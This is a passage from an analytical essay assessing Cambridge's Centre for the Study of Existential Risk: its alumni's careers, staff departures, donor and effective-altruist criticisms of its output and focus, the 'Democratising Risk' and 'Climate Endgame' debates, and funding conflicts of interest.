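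According to his *cv*, Sevilla became a CSER affiliate in 2019, began a doctorate at Aberdeen in 2020 and paused it in 2022, the year he co-founded Epoch. The doctorate was about explaining reasoning in Bayesian networks, a kind of statistical model. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder associated with effective altruism, gave Epoch $1.9 million in 2022 and $6.9 million in 2023.

Forecasting technology does link the visit to Epoch. But Sevilla already had degrees in mathematics and computer engineering and had worked as a deep learning engineer, so he might well have started Epoch without visiting Cambridge. CSER seems more likely to have influenced the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a lesser-known organisation that Sevilla co-founded in 2021, which promotes better management of global risks in Spanish-speaking countries. Its remit is much closer to CSER's than Epoch's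 is, because it covers many kinds of catastrophe and aims to bring science into policy.

CSER also hosted four visiting researchers in the summer of 2019, and its early 2020 update describes their work. Amritha Jayanti wrote a report with Avin on accountability for autonomous weapons and then got a position at Harvard's Belfer Center. Ross Gruetzemacher wrote one paper with Avin and another with Whittlestone, and helped develop Avin's role-playing exercise about the future of AI. The other two worked on a database of the rise and fall of societies and a report on uncertainties about existential risk. These are good results for one summer, but the update mentions a new job only for Jayanti and doesn't say whether the visit helped her get it.

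### Would they have got there anyway?

CSER may have helped these people by teaching them, or by giving them a Cambridge job title and useful contacts. Or it may have been good at hiring people who would have done well anyway. CSER could best find out by using its recruitment records to trace the applicants who narrowly missed out on jobs there. If most of them now have similar careers in AI policy, CSER was mainly good at choosing people. Its jobs probably made a difference if most of those applicants went into unrelated work.

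Without that comparison, the main evidence is what people did before and after their time at CSER. Whittlestone and Maas both continued the work they had been doing in Cambridge, which suggests that CSER gave them more than a credential. But both had relevant experience before they arrived, as did Belfield, who joined in January 2017. According to his own profile, *Haydn Belfield*, he had already worked for a Labour MP in the shadow cabinet and been the first development director of the Centre for Effective Altruism. CSER was hiring people who already knew about policy or moved in the circles that would later employ its staff.

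People from similar institutes took similar jobs, which also points to causes outside CSER. GovAI's founder went to Google DeepMind. Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new 'Philosopher' role* reports that the company also hired Henry Shevlin, associate director of the Leverhulme Centre, as a philosopher from May 2026, to work on machine consciousness and relations between people and AI. GovAI's affiliates include the director of research at LawAI, where Maas works. As AI became more important, companies and think tanks wanted people who had thought about its risks, and few places had them, so a CSER researcher in 2021 would have had good prospects even without learning anything at the centre.

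These institutes overlap, so it is easy to count the same person several times. The Leverhulme Centre hired Whittlestone, CSER lists her among its alumni, GovAI lists her as an affiliate and CLTR employs her, so all four could claim her advice to the government as their own impact.

Lists of successful alumni also leave out people who left the field. Whittlestone and Maas are two of the 29 names on CSER's alumni list, which gives people's old jobs but not their new ones. Avin is still on the staff and Sevilla never was, so neither belongs in that count. Some of the other 27 may be doing equally valuable work on food, finance or biology that has attracted less attention than work on AI, and others may have given up on existential risk entirely. ERA, which runs a summer fellowship for junior researchers in the field, handled this problem better. It published an account of what its former fellows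 were doing, but warned that this was not proof of its impact, which it was evaluating separately.

### The cost to CSER

These departures have taken away much of CSER's expertise in AI. Belfield, Maas, Whittlestone, Ó hÉigeartaigh and José Hernández-Orallo wrote its response to the European Commission's consultation on AI. By early 2025, only Belfield of these five was on CSER's staff list, and even he gave his affiliation as the Leverhulme Centre in a paper written in September 2024. That paper, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025), proposes using access to advanced chips to persuade countries to join international agreements on AI.

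These departures hurt CSER more than they hurt the field. Whittlestone probably had more influence on the government from a think tank than she would have had from a university, and Maas kept up his collaborations with CSER after leaving. Ó hÉigeartaigh's programme is still partly CSER's. But a centre that keeps losing experienced researchers has to keep training new ones, with fewer people to supervise them.

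Competition from richer AI organisations doesn't seem to explain all the departures, because people who worked on other risks left too. CSER announced four new researchers in early 2020. Lara Mani was to study how to communicate global risks, Clarissa Rios Rojas worked on public policy, Catherine Richards was a part-time assistant to Martin Rees, and John Burden was due to start work on AI that July. Five years later, only Mani was still on the staff. Of the three who had left, only Burden had been hired to work on AI.

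Short-term funding is a more likely explanation, though the evidence is circumstantial. When CSER advertised for up to four more researchers in 2020, it said the grant paying for them would run until August 2024. All the grants it had in 2021 were due to end by the middle of 2024. Researchers who know when their funding will end have good reason to look for another job before then.

Whittlestone gave different reasons for leaving. In CLTR's announcement, she said there was "a real opportunity to shape policy" and praised the think tank's working environment and its record of turning academic expertise into results. She did not mention pay or job security, but people rarely do in a new employer's press release.

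## Are the criticisms of CSER's output and focus fair?

Much of the criticism of CSER comes from people who share its aims. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, and its donors want to know which organisations reduce existential risk most cheaply. Some donors concluded that CSER published too little, or on the wrong subjects. By contrast, one of CSER's own researchers complained that the whole field was too narrow.

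### Too few papers?

In December 2016 a donor to AI safety began publishing an annual comparison of organisations in the field. The donor read each year's papers, judged how useful they were and set them against the organisation's budget. CSER did badly. Four years after its founding it had no research on its website. It told the donor it had several papers in peer review but couldn't share them yet.

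Ó hÉigeartaigh answered the criticism a year later. Cambridge dates his job from April 2015, but he said he had been CSER's only employee until that autumn, shared part-time with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and had spent his time fundraising and planning. CSER had therefore been doing research for about one year when the donor first looked at it. New researchers in an unfamiliar subject can rarely get a paper through peer review that fast. This is a good defence of the researchers, though it also means that CSER took nearly three years to hire any.

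By December 2018 the donor accepted that CSER was publishing more, and that delays might explain the earlier gap. The donor now complained that the topics were "somewhat eclectic", which might make the work less effective. In one of that year's papers, Avin proposed awarding some research grants by lottery to make science less cautious. The donor doubted that reforming all of science funding was a practical way to reduce existential risk. That doubt seems right, even if the proposal is a good one.

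The donor also compared CSER with the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), an American think tank that produced a lot of work on very little money. The two organisations gave these figures.

| Year | CSER | GCRI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about $1 million | about $140,000 |
| 2020 | $854,000 | $300,000 |
| 2021 | $1.3 million | $415,000 |

In 2017 the donor gave a significant sum to GCRI and nothing to CSER. Ó hÉigeartaigh had little reason to object, since he had been urging other donors to support GCRI.

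CSER looks worse than GCRI if one divides each organisation's total budget by its number of AI papers. The donor's 2021 review discussed five AI papers led by CSER researchers and five led by GCRI's, which works out at $260,000 a paper for CSER and $83,000 for GCRI. But both budgets also cover work on other subjects. A little under half of CSER's budget went on AI in 2017, and if the share was about half in 2021, its figure falls to $130,000. GCRI's would also fall, by an unknown amount.

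The donor openly left out most work on risks other than AI, and all work on climate change because so many other people work on it. This was reasonable for someone choosing where to give money for AI safety. But the comparison therefore included the cost of a CSER researcher who spent the year on volcanoes or food supplies, and none of that researcher's output.

The reviews also grouped papers by lead organisation, which makes a centre that collaborates a lot look unproductive. They listed both the 2018 report on malicious use and *Future Proof*, the report on British resilience, under the Future of Humanity Institute, noting that CSER researchers had contributed. CSER's parliamentary work hardly counted either. The donor thought it was hard to say who deserved credit for such work, and suspected that lobbying for regulation could turn AI researchers against safety.

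The early complaint about output was fair as a description of CSER's website in 2016, but it was much weaker by 2018. The donor's opinion of CSER's best work also rose. In 2021 the donor called a paper by Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield excellent. The paper examined whether AI companies that cooperate on safety might break European competition law. CSER may still have been expensive for what it produced, but a count of AI papers can't show whether it was.

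### The wrong researchers?

In June 2021 another EA researcher, who worked on forecasting, published short evaluations of organisations associated with longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. For CSER, the evaluator skimmed the research of everyone on the team page and sorted people by how well their work fitted longtermist priorities. The evaluator judged that about five fitted, about four were uncertain cases and about 14 were "unaligned or unproductive". On these figures, roughly three in five of CSER's researchers were doing little that a longtermist donor would want to fund.

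The evaluator did not say who was in which group or give any criteria, so nobody can check the result. The evaluator also advised readers not to use the evaluations for real decisions and admitted significant errors in two earlier, similar projects. The verdict on CSER was an "unmitigated inside view", a personal impression that made no allowance for what CSER's leaders might know. The evaluator passed on an objection from commenters that it was "almost unfairly subjective", and later agreed that it depended on personal ideas about which lines of research were valuable.

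In December 2021 the donor who wrote the annual reviews reported the same impression of CSER. This adds a little support, but the donor cited the evaluation in the same sentence, so the two findings are not independent.

The label "unaligned or unproductive" combines two different faults. An expert on volcanic eruptions who publishes ten good papers a year might be unaligned, while an AI researcher who publishes nothing is unproductive. CSER could address low productivity by managing or hiring people better, but it could address a lack of alignment only by narrowing its remit. The evaluator offered no evidence about how many of the 14 were unproductive.

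Skimming publications also missed some of what CSER did. In the same evaluations, the evaluator praised the APPG for Future Generations as promising and very cheap, at roughly $40,000 for 2020, but was wary of its closeness to CSER. The group began with a paper that CSER staff had supervised, so a donor who liked the APPG had some reason to think better of CSER rather than hold the connection against the APPG.

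Many CSER researchers probably either were not longtermists or were not working on what longtermists consider most urgent. Whether that is a fault depends on one's values. Someone who wants to prevent catastrophes mainly for the sake of the trillions of people who might live in the future will care far more about extinction than about a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity. The difference will matter less to someone who cares mainly about people alive today, and CSER's spread of topics will seem more sensible to them.

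### Or too narrow a field?

Six months after that evaluation, *Democratising Risk* (2021), by Carla Zoe Cremer of the Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp of CSER, criticised the field from the opposite side. Cremer and Kemp objected to what they called the "techno-utopian approach", which they considered the founding and most influential approach to existential risk. Their criticism was of the field in general, but it bears directly on what CSER should study.

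The critique starts with the definition of existential risk. In the version they published three years later, Cremer and Kemp (2024) objected that the usual definition covers the loss of a very large amount of future value, not just human extinction. What counts as value then depends on contested beliefs. These include utilitarianism, which judges actions by the total well-being they produce, and transhumanism, the hope of using technology to go beyond the limits of human biology. On this definition, a peaceful world that never developed advanced technology could count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died early.

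Cremer and Kemp say that most people don't hold these beliefs, yet the field claims to speak for humanity. They think this is undemocratic, especially as the approach suits the interests of elites who are helping to create the risks. They also think it is dangerous, because if almost any sacrifice is justified to protect an enormous future, governments could use the argument to justify extreme measures. Their example is a paper in which Nick Bostrom suggested that very intrusive policing and surveillance might be one of the few ways to survive if technology makes the destruction of civilisation likely by default.

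Cremer and Kemp also wanted better methods for assessing risk and dealing with uncertainty. They proposed separating the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society, so that people with different values could use the same findings. They wanted a more diverse field and more democratic control over its policy recommendations.

Readers raised good objections when Cremer introduced the paper on an EA forum, in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (Cremer, 2021). Several said it covered too much and argued too little. For example, the paper asked why slowing down dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones was more feasible than banning the dangerous ones. One reader complained that it ignored obvious counterarguments. Cremer replied that the paper was meant to list unanswered questions, like a research agenda, and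 that nobody expected other papers in the field to answer every objection.

There was a similar dispute about Bostrom. Critics pointed out that he had presented the argument as a hypothesis and discussed the dangers of surveillance at length. Cremer answered that Bostrom had published it in a policy journal with a box of policy implications, so what mattered was how policymakers would read it. Both points are fair. Cremer and Kemp made Bostrom sound more committed to surveillance than he was, but he was addressing policymakers and could expect them to look for policies in what he wrote.

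Cremer and Kemp suggested that people who value virtue, freedom or equality might not mind a long future without industry. A reader replied that nearly half of all children died before adulthood in societies like that, and called such a future abhorrent. This objection has some force even for people with different values, since few of them would be indifferent to children dying. Cremer and Kemp's paper treats the attachment to technological progress mainly as a belief of transhumanists, which is a weakness.

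Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was leading CSER again by then, had read an earlier draft. According to Cremer, he called it polemical and advised the two of them to concentrate on one part and to compare the techno-utopian approach with its alternatives. In the discussion, he said only that he had not read the published version but imagined it was much improved.

CSER cannot satisfy both sets of critics. The evaluator wanted more researchers who shared longtermist priorities, while Cremer and Kemp wanted fewer researchers to take those priorities for granted. If CSER followed Cremer and Kemp's advice and hired people from more disciplines with more varied values, it would have more "unaligned" researchers. CSER's breadth is a reasonable answer to Cremer and Kemp's complaint, provided the broader work is good.

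### Climate change as a test

Climate change is the best test of this, because many longtermists think it is unlikely to cause extinction and already gets plenty of attention. In August 2022 Kemp and ten co-authors published "Climate Endgame" in *PNAS*, the journal of the American National Academy of Sciences. They argued that researchers had dangerously neglected the possibility that climate change could lead to worldwide collapse or even extinction. They did not claim that either was likely, but proposed a research agenda on how extreme warming could cause mass deaths, how one disaster could set off others, and how vulnerable societies are to such cascades.

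Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie objected in the same journal. They agreed that scientists should study the worst cases, but said that climate research already relied heavily on scenarios with implausibly high emissions. Kemp's group replied that catastrophic climate risks were plausible and neglected. An EA researcher who had written a long report on climate change rejected related work by Florian Jehn and colleagues, who had counted how often climate research mentions different amounts of warming. He said it was plainly false that scientists ignore warming above 3°C.

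Part of this disagreement is about what "neglected" means. The critics are right that climate researchers often model very high emissions, so high temperatures have not been ignored. That is compatible with Kemp's claim that few people have studied what extreme warming would do to societies, because a model of temperature or rainfall doesn't show whether harvests would fail in several regions at once or whether governments would go to war over food. Extreme warming could also happen without extreme emissions, if the climate is more sensitive than expected.

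This is mostly a factual question, which one could answer by counting studies of famine, conflict and collapse instead of studies that mention high temperatures. It is harder to decide how much money the subject deserves. A longtermist could agree with everything in "Climate Endgame" and still prefer to fund work on AI, because the chance of extinction from AI seems higher.

J. B. Ruhl and R. K. Craig, two American law professors, wrote a second letter. In *Reply to Ruhl and Craig*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) insisted that the assessment and governance of extreme climate risks had to be legitimate and democratic. Kemp and Cremer had made much the same demand of the whole field a year earlier.

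Judged as academic work, "Climate Endgame" counts in favour of CSER's broad focus. Kemp's co-authors included well-known climate scientists such as Tim Lenton and Johan Rockström, and critics from outside the existential risk community answered the paper in a leading journal. It would be odd to call it unproductive, but that does not mean climate change was the best use of Kemp's time.

### Present harms

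People outside EA often object that talk of human extinction distracts from the harm AI is doing now. Human Brain Project researchers made an early version of this objection in CSER's special issue of *Futures*.

The objection fits some of CSER's best-known AI work poorly. The 2018 report on malicious use covered only roughly the next five years. The donor who reviewed AI safety organisations had the opposite complaint, that the report hardly covered existential risk, and thought its main benefit might be to build credibility for later. The objection also fits Whittlestone poorly, given her concern about diffuse harms.

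Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, who was then at CSER, responded to the wider dispute in 2021. They argued that people worried about present harms and people worried about future catastrophes could support many of the same policies without agreeing on why. Public quarrels between the two groups made both look less credible, which helped those who saw AI mainly as a race between countries.

This works well for policies that both groups want, such as independent audits or a shared record of incidents. It doesn't help a funder who must choose between research on biased algorithms and research on extinction. Evidence could change people's views on how likely a catastrophe is, but they also disagree about how much weight to give people who do not exist yet, which evidence cannot settle. CSER is also too small to have diverted much money from other work. Any harm of this kind would have come from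 drawing the attention of politicians and journalists away from other problems.

### Who pays?

The investments of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder and funder of CSER, raise a more specific concern. In 2021 he led the first large investment in Anthropic, now one of the leading AI companies. The same year, Whittlestone published the paper on government monitoring of AI with Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. A CSER researcher was therefore advising governments about AI companies with a founder of a company in which CSER's own co-founder had just invested.

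This is a conflict of interest, though it doesn't prove that anyone changed their conclusions. Whittlestone and Clark's proposal would have subjected Anthropic to closer scrutiny, and the reporting rules that Belfield and colleagues later supported would have burdened it. A cynic could reply that established companies sometimes welcome rules that smaller rivals find harder to follow. CSER's researchers should disclose such connections whenever they write about AI companies, so that readers can take them into account.

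Cremer gave more direct evidence that donors can affect what researchers say, even without asking for anything. She and Kemp showed *Democratising Risk* to more than 20 reviewers and went through 28 versions. Some senior scholars, whom she did not name, tried to stop them from publishing it, largely because they feared it would offend important funders. Cremer and Kemp lost friends and collaborators, and worried that donors would stop supporting their institutions, including CSER. Cremer admitted that she did not know whether the fears about funding were justified.

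Several funders replied that they were not hostile to criticism. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, offered to help find money for serious criticism of the movement. A commenter wrote that whoever had warned Cremer and Kemp did not speak for Open Philanthropy, and the head of EA Funds said the organization was interested in paying for critiques. Although such promises are easy to make in public after a paper has come out, they carry some weight because others could hold the funders to them.

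If researchers believe that criticism will lose them their grants, they will keep quiet even when the donors are tolerant. One commenter on Cremer's post stayed anonymous for this reason, expecting that open disagreement would ruin any chance of a job or a grant in the movement. Cremer wanted organisations to rely less on EA money and on technology billionaires. More varied funding would help CSER even if none of its current donors has ever interfered, because its researchers would have less to lose by annoying any one of them.

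CSER seems to have tolerated this dissent. Kemp still worked there when "Climate Endgame" came out, eight months after his paper with Cremer. In September 2024 Cremer and Kemp republished their critique as a 50-page chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*, edited by CSER's SJ Beard and Tom Hobson. A CSER paper that criticised Anthropic by name would be a harder test of that tolerance, because it is easier for a centre to publish an attack on its donors' philosophy than one on their investments.
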